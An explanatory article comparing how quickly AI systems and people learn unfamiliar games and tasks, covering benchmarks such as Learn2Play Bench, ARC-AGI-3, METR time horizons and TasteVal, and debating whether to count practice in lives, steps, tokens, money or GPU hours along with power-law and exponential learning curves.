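Researchers are still working on the hardest games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a program that discovers reusable skills, such as crossing a room, and chooses among them as if each were a single move. On ten games that require long exploration or planning, it outperforms all other programs that learn from a single stream of play, with the largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

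General-purpose models do not dominate this benchmark as they do ARC-AGI-3. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 30 seconds of play in each of 20 games. It also compares them with programs trained separately on 16 of those games, which came first on 14. The ranking measures skill, not learning speed, since the specialized programs had practiced the games they were tested on. The paper reports no learning curve for the general models.

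### Practice counted in lives

Atari games are decades old, and a person or language model may already know a lot about them. Several research groups have therefore used games written in the Video Game Description Language, in which a short text defines the objects, what happens when they collide, and how a player wins or loses. Players see only colored squares and have to work out the rules.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used ten of these games and measured practice in lives. They recruited 122 people online and excluded two who failed to complete a single level in three or more games. The rest each played five games of four levels, and had to win each level to reach the next. People had 15 lives per game, but the researchers report results for the first ten. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 20 cents per game for finishing more levels with fewer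 lives, which gave them a reason to be careful that ARC Prize's participants lacked.

The computer player reasoned explicitly about the game's rules. It kept 20 candidate versions of them, ran each as a simulation, and favored those that best explained what had happened so far. It then sought out collisions for which the candidates predicted different outcomes, because those would teach it the most. After each move it had to wait four frames, to imitate human reaction time.

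Within ten lives, the median player solved nine of the ten games and the program solved all ten. A reinforcement learning agent descended from DQN didn't complete any levels. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, never completed more than one level per game.

In one of the games, *relational*, the player has to find out which objects combine into useful ones. The median doesn't show how widely people's results varied in this game. About 25% of people tested the combinations systematically and learned as fast as the program, while 40% didn't complete even two levels. In *avoidGeorge*, which requires quick planning, the program's median was four levels and the human median was zero.

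Colas and colleagues summarize each learning curve by the area under it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Learning early and ending high both increase this area. For evenly spaced rounds, it is close to an average of all the scores, which is 51.4 for Ines and 60.1 for Karl, so Karl has the larger area even though Ines finishes nine points ahead. The study used the area to measure the value of advice. People who read a message from an earlier player needed a median of 2.25 attempts instead of 4, and their area rose by 0.12. With similar advice, the program went from 2.5 attempts to 1.25, and its area rose by 0.04.

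A life is a convenient unit of practice because it is the same for humans and AI systems, but the amount of experience in a life varies. A player who runs into a deadly square after two seconds has learned one fact, while a player who avoids everything and watches for a minute may have learned five without losing a life.

### Practice counted in steps

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of game and counted steps, which correspond to actions. Its human data came from 32 adults who had played inside a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels. A level restarted after each win or loss, and the next one began after 60 seconds, even if the player had not won. People won at least once on 1,303 of the 1,728 levels they played, or 75%, ranging from 49% in Plaque Attack to 93% in Zelda.

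The researchers tested eight open-weight language models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. The models had no time limit, but they had a limited number of steps and had to win a level twice in a row to move on. Their prompt also described in general terms how such games work. To make the human records comparable, Botos and colleagues dropped everything a person did on a level after two wins in a row, and treated a person who never won twice in a row as stuck there. This is reasonable, but the scanner schedule's 60-second limit censored some people's attempts, and they may have been about to win.

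The main measure was the number of steps to the first win on a level. Averaged over the games, the median was 73 steps for people, 65 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 71 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 4,657 for a version of DQN trained from scratch on each game. The better language models therefore learned how a level worked about as quickly as people did.

But these medians include only the levels that a player won, so a learner who solves the easy levels quickly and fails the hard ones gets a misleadingly good median. The models did fail more often than people, solving between 11% and 65% of levels. An appendix puts DeepSeek V3.2, the best of the models, at 87% and people at 76%, apparently because the appendix leaves out levels that a player never reached. Whether the model or the people scored higher depended on how the researchers treated those levels.

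The study's results after the first win are its best evidence for repeated practice. If a player has understood a level, the next win should take fewer steps. People needed a median of 32 steps for each later win, and the models needed between 45 and 88. The models' written reasoning explains much of this gap. On the second attempt, they often replayed the route that had won the first time, even when they had described a shorter one. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. Measuring only the first win would have made the models look more like people than they were.

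### Twenty games with hidden rules

Learn2Play Bench, a set of text games by Li and colleagues, was designed to produce learning curves. Players attempt the five hardest games ten times each instead of five. Each of these games counts three times as much as any other, and together they make up half of the total score. Every model plays the full series of attempts at each game three times, starting each series with no memory of the others. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible result.

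Two of the measures describe improvement. One is the slope of a fitted line, as calculated earlier for Ines and Karl. The other is the learning gain:

- learning gain = average of the last few scores − average of the first few scores, using three scores at each end in a ten-attempt game and two in a five-attempt game

Ines would have a learning gain of 51.7 and Karl a gain of 13. The gain does not depend on the middle of a curve, so it is the same for someone who improved at the second attempt and someone who improved by the same amount only near the end.

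The table shows the four strongest models in OpenCode, a coding harness, along with one model in a second harness and two human results.

| Player | Learning slope | Learning gain | Average score | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 5.22 | 23.0 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 5.88 | 23.8 | 56.1 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 5.13 | 21.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
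| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 6.30 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 6.59 | 27.1 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Best human player of each game | 7.33 | 21.6 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| All human players | 2.72 | 10.4 | 31.2 | 43.6 |

The earlier contrast between Claude Opus 5.5, the highest scorer, and Qwen 3.8 Max, the fastest improver, also holds for peak score and learning gain. But it comes from comparing models in a single harness. In OpenCode, Claude Opus 5 trails the other three models on gain and slope, while in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, it leads every agent in the study on all four measures.

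The human results vary even more, since the best players improved faster than any model and the average participant improved more slowly than any model in the table.

Li and colleagues checked that the slopes reflect learning by testing some models with no memory between attempts. Claude Opus 5 had a slope of −1.08 without memory and 2.87 when its prompt contained a complete record of its earlier attempts. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the slopes were 0.42 and 4.69. The models hardly improved without this record, so their gains came from using it.

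### Memorizing the answers

A player who repeats the same game can improve by remembering what worked, without understanding why. Atari researchers found early on that a program starting from the same position every time can memorize a long series of moves, so the Frostbite comparison used scores from tests that began at varied points in games played by humans.

Learn2Play Bench has ten games that stay the same at every attempt and ten that change. In *Poisoner*, one of the games that change, the player chooses dishes for a king from a different menu each time, but the king's tastes stay the same. In one series, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness didn't matter to him.

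To measure how much of the improvement was memorizing, Li and colleagues had models play the ten changing games in two ways. In one, the characters and layouts changed at every attempt while the rules stayed the same, and in the other, the model played the same version ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope of the seven models when nothing changed, at 4.90, but its slope fell to 2.23 when the games changed, and it ranked sixth. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 3.72 to 1.78. Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved faster when the games changed.

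More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's apparent learning speed therefore depended on seeing the same thing again. This is a serious problem for any comparison that repeats a fixed game. A practical solution is to change the game's surface between attempts and keep its rules. The researchers didn't run the same pair of conditions with people, so nobody knows how much of the human slope comes from memory.

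### When the player stops trying

The case for comparing whole learning curves assumes that people and models both keep trying to improve until practice ends, but models sometimes don't. In *GemForge*, players fuse gems into more valuable ones. After one fusion failed, Claude Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" in its notes, then repeated a plan worth 426 points in a game where the maximum is 791.

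People were somewhat less likely to settle in this way. In the games that stay the same, the top three human players' actions in consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for Claude Opus 5 under several memory methods. After a drop in score, the human players set a new personal best on the next attempt 13 times out of 39, and the model did so 52 times out of 238. The difference is only suggestive because the numbers are small and come from repeated observations of the same players.

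For people, practice is tiring, and it costs researchers money. Two hours on each of 49 games comes to almost 100 hours, which may be why DeepMind's baseline rests on one person. Studies with more people have allowed much less practice. Tsividis and colleagues asked for 15 minutes, participants in the brain scanner had nine minutes per game, and Colas and colleagues' participants finished five games in a median of 49 minutes. Researchers therefore know only the beginning of the human learning curve well.

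Even over five attempts, people may lose interest. In Learn2Play's *Model Auditor*, the player sends test inputs to a machine and then has to predict what it will do. The two people with the highest peak scores tested thoroughly at first and then almost stopped. One used 40 tests on the first attempt, then 17, 17, 1 and 0. The other used 17, then 40, and none after that. On its fourth attempt, Claude Opus 5 started writing programs to search for the rule, and it scored 100 on that attempt and the next. People were not allowed to use code. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two players were tired, frustrated or confident that they had found the answer, and a flat stretch in a human learning curve could have any of these causes.

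## The case for counting time, tokens and money

Attempts, lives, steps and actions measure how much contact a learner has with a task, but not how much the learner thinks between moves, whether by studying the screen for ten minutes or generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Researchers who prefer to count time, tokens or money regard that thinking as part of the resources used in learning. A company deciding whether to give an unfamiliar job to a new employee or an AI agent pays for hours or tokens, so it has little reason to care how many keys either one presses.

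### The same runs in four units

ARC Prize publishes the cost of its test runs along with their scores, so anyone can redo the ARC-AGI-3 comparison in dollars. It reports that the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% and beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels cost $17,332. The run used the semi-private games, and if it covered all 55 of them, it cost about $315 per game.

People cost much less than Astra. Their minimum fee came to $12.78 per game at nine games a session, or $19 at the six attempts per person that the Foundation's totals imply. The $5 bonus for solving a game raised the lower figure to $17.78. At nine games a session, Astra cost about 25 times as much as a player who failed a game and 18 times as much as one who solved it.

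| Unit | People | GPT-6 Astra | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | Median of those who completed it | 51.7% fewer on average | Astra |
| Money per game | $12.78 in pay, before bonuses | About $315 in usage fees | People |
| Wall-clock time per game | 7.4 minutes (median attempt) | Not published | Unknown |
| Electricity per game | 0.067 cents (brain only) | Not published | Unknown |

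The last row comes from ARC Prize's argument that most of a participant's fee pays for their time and willingness, so the energy a brain uses is a closer match for what an AI uses. The row assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, so a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents. Dividing Astra's $315 by the human 0.067 cents gives a ratio of about 470,000, but that ratio isn't very informative because OpenAI's fee also covers chips, buildings, staff and any profit, while the human figure covers only electricity. The human figure should be compared with the cost of the electricity Astra used, which ARC Prize doesn't estimate.

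The time comparison with people is also incomplete. ARC Prize reports only that Astra ran about 3.66 times faster when the harness preserved its reasoning, on games it solved both with and without that feature. Results from other tasks don't show whether Astra would be faster than people, since agents were slower than people at operating on-screen controls and much faster at office work.

Counting money puts a person's hour and a model's tokens on one scale, but it also brings in factors unrelated to learning. A median attempt of 7.4 minutes costs $2.47 at $20 an hour and $14.68 at $119 an hour, although the player learns at the same speed. If a provider halves its prices, its model appears to learn twice as fast.

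Letting a model think more can lower its total cost. With its reasoning preserved, Astra cost less at each higher reasoning setting, from $23,457 at "none" down to $17,332 at the maximum. This is probably because every move requires another call to the model, which has to process the history again, so a model that plans well makes fewer calls.

Tokens seem to avoid the problem of prices, but a raw token count treats very different amounts of computing as equal. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, therefore weight tokens by their cost. For Claude models, the formula is:

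- billed tokens = new input + 5 × output + 0.1 × input reread from a cache + 2 × input written to the cache

A cache stores work so that the model doesn't have to process the same text from scratch. A call that rereads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 2,000 new ones uses 102,000 tokens but counts as 20,000 billed tokens. Billed tokens are weighted by list price, so they measure money in a way that doesn't change when a provider's prices rise or fall together.

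PRO-LONG uses this measure to compare its own harness with others on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with PRO-LONG's harness and 45.1% with a rival harness, WorldModeler, which used 5.8 times as many tokens. Unlike the difference in tokens, the difference in score is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Rating tasks by human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

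METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people to attempt each task and combines their successful times into a single duration. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human duration. The curve can be written as:

- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them eight hours.

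METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not agents. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. That doesn't mean the agent works for two hours or learns at a human pace. METR doesn't report how long agents take, because that varies with the provider and the setup, though it says they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

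The people METR hires are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. They know their field but not the particular task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the project would be faster. METR's times are therefore relevant to learning, because they include the time a capable newcomer needs to understand an unfamiliar project.

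#### People who don't finish

METR estimates how long a task takes people by taking the geometric mean of the successful times and leaving out the failures. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of one and four is two, so METR would call this a two-hour task. An ordinary average of the two successes would give 2.5 hours. The third attempt is censored at eight hours, meaning we know only that it would have taken longer than that. The simplest way to include it is to assume that everyone has the same constant chance of finishing in any hour. The estimated average is then the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, or 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 hours.

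One of the method's main developers explains in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, so METR didn't use the hours spent on failed attempts to estimate the task's length. The developer accepts that including those hours would make the estimates longer.

Leaving out people who failed a task makes humans look faster and AI look worse. LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The models succeed on the same tasks, but those tasks count as longer. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline has the same bias, because it is the median for people who completed the level.

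*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with people's actual success rates, which also fall as tasks get longer. It fits a curve to the human success rate and looks for the task length at which the model's curve crosses it. Up to that length, the model is more reliable than the people METR hired. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The result depends heavily on how hard the people were trying, and METR has given the human success rates little weight.

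#### Tasks too long to time

Timing people becomes expensive as tasks get longer. When METR (2026) expanded its collection of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR had warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on this collection.

METR published its latest version on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment.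 When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The added tasks test more of what researchers do, but they rely less on the method's original strength, which was that people had been timed doing the tasks.

Even accurate human times are an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

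These problems affect the level of a time horizon more than its growth. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The method is better for measuring how fast AI systems improve than for judging whether one matches a person.

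### Counting experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human researchers in units of computing time. It measures the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste. Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The researcher proposes an experiment, sees the result, and proposes another.

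To keep programming skill out of the comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test describe each experiment in words, and a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran it on a single graphics processor (GPU). A run ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever came first. The human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, which was not told whether it was working for a person or a model.

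The 24 experts, at least two for each task, all had research experience related to their task. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert, a much harder standard than the median newcomer in ARC-AGI-3.

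The main measure is the compute multiplier:

- compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

The expert's and model's runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores, counting the lower-scoring run as taking its full 40 hours. If the model passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, it is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. They then take the geometric mean of the multipliers over all runs and tasks.

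Claude Opus 5.5 had the best multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed less than half the GPU time the best expert needed to get equally far. OpenAI's o1, a much older model, had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert could match its final result in about three of the 40 hours.

In TasteVal, "efficient" therefore means using few GPU hours to run and score experiments. The model's reasoning runs elsewhere and isn't counted in the formula, and Jaffe and Sherburn set no limit on the tokens it can generate within the 120 hours. ARC-AGI-3 follows a similar principle but counts key presses instead of GPU hours. The reason for counting experiments is that if a laboratory's progress depends on how many it can run, a researcher who needs half as many is worth as much as a second set of GPUs.

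In the same runs, Opus 5.5's lead over human experts is 2.3 to 1 in GPU hours but about 32 to 1 in dollars. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including salary at $119 an hour. GPU time makes up at most $100 of either figure. On ARC-AGI-3, people cost less than AI systems because a newcomer needs only a few minutes for a game, whereas an expert needs days for a research problem.

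More reasoning can also improve the multiplier while raising the total cost. Jaffe and Sherburn built a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning during each experiment until the experiment finished or the model had written 200,000 tokens. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient with GPU time as the ordinary version but cost 53% more in total. That trade would probably suit a laboratory short of GPUs but might not suit one short of money. The efficiency gain is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18.

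The trend also depends on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, which don't account for GPU time, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

### When planning is free

Games make it particularly easy to replace actions with computing. An agent that can write code can build a simulator of the game and try out moves there, and only its moves in the real game count.

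PRO-LONG's harness records every observation, action and outcome in a log file and lets the agent search the file with code. Its instructions are about 30 lines long. It wasn't designed to produce simulators, but the agent built them on its own initiative. In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predicted the result of each move and extended them when later levels introduced switches. It then found routes of more than 50 actions using a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. It scored 100% in all five runs. The same model without the log averaged 34.2%.

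GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG. It wrote a program to find its way through tu93, a maze with guards. It then added programs for combat and for guards on patrol, and a script to check its predictions against what had happened.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built around a simulator, a program the agent writes to predict what each action will do. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to search for a plan. As the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it as soon as the game departs from the prediction. With Claude Fable 5, Schema finished all 25 public games using 57% as many actions as the human baselines.

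To measure planning's contribution, Zeng and colleagues removed the planner from a version of their agent that used Claude Opus 4.8. On the fifth level of ls20, the agent needed 65 actions with the planner and 233 without it. The agent without the planner already had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves it had made so far. It understood the rules it had met, but it took more actions because it worked out its routes itself. This is only one level, but it is good evidence that two learners who know about equally much can need very different numbers of actions.

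Supporters of action counts reply that the measure is meant to reward working things out in advance, which is what an agent does when it plans in a simulator. People also think between moves, and the count leaves out that thinking too. Zeng and colleagues add that real experiments can be expensive. If every test of a new material takes a week, the best learner is the one that needs the fewest tests, even if it spends the most time thinking.

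This argument is convincing where thinking means reasoning about what the rules might be, but less so where it means a computer search. People can look a few moves ahead, but nobody can go through every combined position of two blocks in their head to find a route of 50 moves. The participants in ARC Prize's study had no code interpreter or scratchpad, and ARC Prize says Astra's results in PRO-LONG reflect the model and its tools together. A system can also use the simulator for the blind search that the action count was meant to penalize, and that search isn't counted.

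A simulator helps only once it has the rules right, though, and the agent can learn the rules only from moves in the real game. When Zeng and colleagues removed the check against past events, one revision of the agent's program in the game ar25 reduced its agreement with the history from 97.7% to 65.2%. Uncounted computing therefore can't remove the need to explore, but it can remove nearly all the wasted moves after the rules are known. Suppose that a person and an agent both need 18 actions to discover the rules of a level whose shortest solution is 12. The agent finds that solution and finishes in 30 actions, while the person takes a few wrong turns and finishes in 40. The agent uses 25% fewer actions, although both learned the rules equally fast.

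Some of Astra's 51.7% lead over the human baseline may come from such better routes. Astra had no code tools in that run, but it could plan at length in its reasoning.

Using fewer actions doesn't always take more computing. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games in which players have to discover hidden rules with few lives. At medium reasoning effort, the model lost 34 lives with Schema and 96 with a basic harness. Its token cost per completed level, averaged over three reasoning settings, was also lower with Schema, at $3.40 against $4.00. It spent more on the early levels, when it was writing its programs, and less on levels 9 to 14, when it could reuse them.

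### What counts as one action

Comparing action counts requires agreement on what an action is. The Foundation defines an action in *ARC-AGI-3* as a turn in which the player submits a command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Several common situations are hard to classify under that definition.

A click on an empty cell may change nothing on the screen, so a literal reading of the definition excludes it. But leaving such clicks out of the count would miss much of the aimless trying that the Foundation wants to penalize.

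The Foundation uses "moves" and "turns" interchangeably, but in PRO-LONG an agent can submit up to 20 actions in one turn. The harness counts each action. Counting turns instead would make the same agent look up to 20 times as efficient. Submitting actions in batches saves tokens, because the model doesn't have to read the board after every move, but it can waste actions. When Zeng and colleagues let Schema finish its plans without checking each step, 58% of its actions on the ten hardest games came after the game had departed from its prediction, when a person watching the screen would usually have stopped.

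In ARC-AGI-3, an action can produce a series of frames, such as an object sliding across the screen, but it still counts as one action. Atari researchers usually count frames instead. Atari 100k allows about two hours of play, in which a program makes 100,000 decisions. A person makes far fewer deliberate moves in that time, so an equal number of frames gives the program many more decisions.

The Foundation let participants restart a level. Fox and colleagues list the reset among the game's actions, but the Foundation doesn't, and it doesn't say whether the actions before a reset stay in the total. Suppose a player explores for 30 actions, restarts, and finishes in 12. The count could be 12, 42, or, if the reset itself is an action, 43. If this player set the baseline, an AI that took 24 actions would score 25% on the level with a count of 12, and the maximum with either of the other counts.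 Some participants restarted levels they had already solved to save actions, so they presumably expected the earlier ones not to count.

A model can think for as long as it likes without risk in a turn-based game, but delays can hurt its performance in a game that keeps moving. Colas and colleagues' program far outperformed people in the game that demanded quick planning, even with its built-in delay. A large language model that needs several seconds to answer would instead be at a disadvantage, and an ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure how well it would cope.

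## How much practice the comparison should allow

Researchers also have to decide how long people and AI systems practice before the comparison, whichever unit they count in. The length matters because the learner who improves faster over ten rounds may not improve faster over a hundred. Psychologists have fitted formulas to practice records since at least the 1920s, and most of their findings suggest that a learner does not have a single speed.

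### The power law of practice

People get faster at a task the more often they do it, but each new trial helps less than the one before. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a single formula, the power law of practice, describes this across human skills:

- T(n) = A + B·n^(−α)

T(n) is the time a person takes on trial n. A is the time that remains however much the person practices, such as the time their fingers need to reach the buttons, so it sets the plateau. B is the time above that minimum on the first trial, so the starting level is A + B. The exponent α is the learning rate. Each time practice doubles, the time above A shrinks by the same percentage, about 13% if α is 0.2 and 29% if α is 0.5.

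*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) uses a version without A. Its test case is a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons that match the lights that are on. The lights can form 1,023 patterns, and response times followed a power law for more than 75,000 trials.

Rosenbloom and Newell explain the shape of the curve by chunking, which means handling several things as one familiar unit. In their computer model, a trial takes 13 processing steps plus 31 for every pattern the model handles. A trial with five lit lights takes 168 steps if the model handles the lights one at a time, and 44 if it has stored all five as one chunk. Small patterns come up often, so the model learns them early. Larger ones save more time but seldom recur, so improvement slows.

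Rosenbloom and Newell's model had a working method from the start. They remarked that AI research on learning had mostly studied how programs find a first correct method, and that the programs stopped learning once they had one, whereas people keep improving long after they can do a task perfectly. The power law describes that later improvement, so there is no reason to expect it to describe how long a person needs to work out what an unfamiliar game is about.

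A second run at the same level would help separate exploration from execution in ARC-AGI-3's action count. Botos and colleagues' study of colored-square games has enough data for a rough estimate. People needed a median of 73 steps for their first win on a level and 32 for each later win, so finding out how the level worked took them about 41 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro needed 65 steps for its first win, and no model needed fewer than 45 for a later win, so finding out how the level worked took DeepSeek at most 20 steps. By this estimate, the model explored less than half as much as people did, although it needed only 11% fewer steps for its first win.

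The subtraction is crude, partly because the difference between two medians isn't always the median of the differences. It also fails for a learner that repeats its first route with all the detours, as the smaller Qwen models often did, because the two runs are then equally long and the difference is zero, however much the learner explored in the first run.

### The exponential alternative

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) attacked the power law in a paper called *The Power Law Repealed*. They found that when they looked at one person at a time, an exponential curve usually fitted better:

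- T(n) = A + B·e^(−r·(n − 1))

A and B mean the same as before, e is about 2.718, and r is the learning rate. On an exponential curve, a person removes the same share of the remaining excess time on every trial, about 9.5% if r is 0.1. On a power curve, that share keeps falling. If α is 0.5, it falls from 4.7% between trials 10 and 11 to 0.5% between trials 100 and 101.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown, Mewhort and Heathcote, 2018) later compared the candidate laws and found that a delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. On that curve, people improve slowly at first and then settle into the steady proportional gains of an ordinary exponential.

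Predictions from a short test depend on the choice of formula. If a learner takes 100 seconds on trial 1 and 63 on trial 10, several curves pass through both points but give different times for later trials.

| Curve | Trial 1 | Trial 10 | Trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, A = 0 | 100 s | 63 s | 40 s |
| Exponential, A = 0 | 100 s | 63 s | 0.6 s |
| Exponential, A = 50 | 100 s | 63 s | 50 s |

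The trials in between would help somewhat to choose among the curves, but ten noisy results from one player contain little information about where that player would level off. Most human records in this field are about that short. To measure where people level off, researchers have to let them practice until they stop improving.

### Two learners who change places

Learner 1 takes 100·n^(−0.2) seconds on trial n, and Learner 2 takes 300·n^(−0.5) seconds. Both follow the power law with A at zero.

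| Trial | 1 | 10 | 39 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 (seconds) | 100 | 63 | 48 | 40 |
| Learner 2 (seconds) | 300 | 95 | 48 | 30 |

The curves cross where 100·n^(−0.2) = 300·n^(−0.5). Dividing both sides by 100 and multiplying by n^0.5 gives n^0.3 = 3, so n is about 38.9. For the same two learners, a test of ten trials would put Learner 1 well ahead, and a test of a hundred would favor Learner 2.

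The crossing also depends on the unit. If the test counts total practice time, Learner 2's slow early trials keep that learner's total above Learner 1's well past trial 39, until around trial 158, when both have practiced for almost two hours.

Slopes also depend on which trials are measured. Learner 1 gets faster by an average of 6.9 seconds per trial over the first five trials, 4.1 over the first ten, and 0.08 between trials 91 and 100, although the exponent is 0.2 throughout. Ines's slope also fell, from 11.1 points per round over five rounds to 7.4 over ten.

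Learn2Play Bench's overall slope combines five-attempt and ten-attempt games. Every player faces the same combination, so the benchmark can rank them. But its slopes aren't comparable with those from a benchmark that uses, say, twenty attempts.

Score ceilings also make it hard to predict from rates of improvement which model would lead after more attempts. Qwen 3.8 Max improved faster than Claude Opus 5.5 but averaged 9.9 points less. Their fitted lines, if extended, would meet at about 109, but the best possible result in most games is 100. The lines would have to bend before they crossed, so the slopes don't show which model would end up ahead.

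Points are also harder to gain near the top of a scale. A player who goes from 90 to 95 has closed half the remaining gap to 100, while one who goes from 50 to 55 has closed a tenth of it. A slope in points counts these gains as equal. Educational researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. On that scale, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. Neither scale is the single correct one, so a claim that one learner improves faster than another should hold on both.

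*Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* recommends making learning rate the main outcome of a study wherever possible. It argues that a slope between two tests is much less informative than a curve that follows people all the way to competence. This is good advice, but even a full curve can mislead if it describes a group rather than an individual.

### Averages that no learner followed

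Suppose ten people learn a task with a single trick to it. The first finds the trick on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on up to the tenth, and each goes from 0% to 100% in one step. The group's average rises in a straight line by ten points per trial. After trial 5 it is 50%, a score nobody ever had. The slope of that line measures how far apart the ten discoveries were, not how suddenly each person learned.

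The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average learning curve doesn't establish the shape of its members' curves. In an analysis of animal learning by Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), for example, most individuals began responding to a signal for food rather abruptly, after delays that varied a great deal between animals, even though the group average rose gradually.

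Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion and fitted a separate curve to each rat in an experiment where the animals learned to approach a food dispenser. The rats often started late, as Gallistel and colleagues would have expected, but then improved relatively gradually. An exponential curve with a threshold fitted the records equally well. Under that model, a rat learns something on every trial, but the learning shows only once it is strong enough to produce a response.

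Benchmarks that count completed levels have a threshold of this kind. An agent that has learned four of a game's five rules may still fail the level and score the same as an agent that has learned none. When it learns the fifth, its score jumps, so a sudden rise in score may reflect only a small gain in understanding.

Averaging may also explain why the power law came to look universal. Suppose two people start with the same excess time and both follow exponential curves, one removing half of the remaining excess on every trial and the other removing 5%. Their average excess falls by 27.5% on the first trial but by only about 5% per trial ten trials later, because the quick learner has almost nothing left to gain. This shrinking proportional gain is characteristic of a power law, even though each person's proportional gain is constant.

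Learn2Play's averages over three series of attempts per game could hide the same thing. If a model began to succeed at a game on attempt 2 in one series, attempt 5 in another and attempt 9 in the third, its average would look like steady progress. For games that depend on one discovery, the number of attempts before the first success is a better summary, with the separate series printed beside it.

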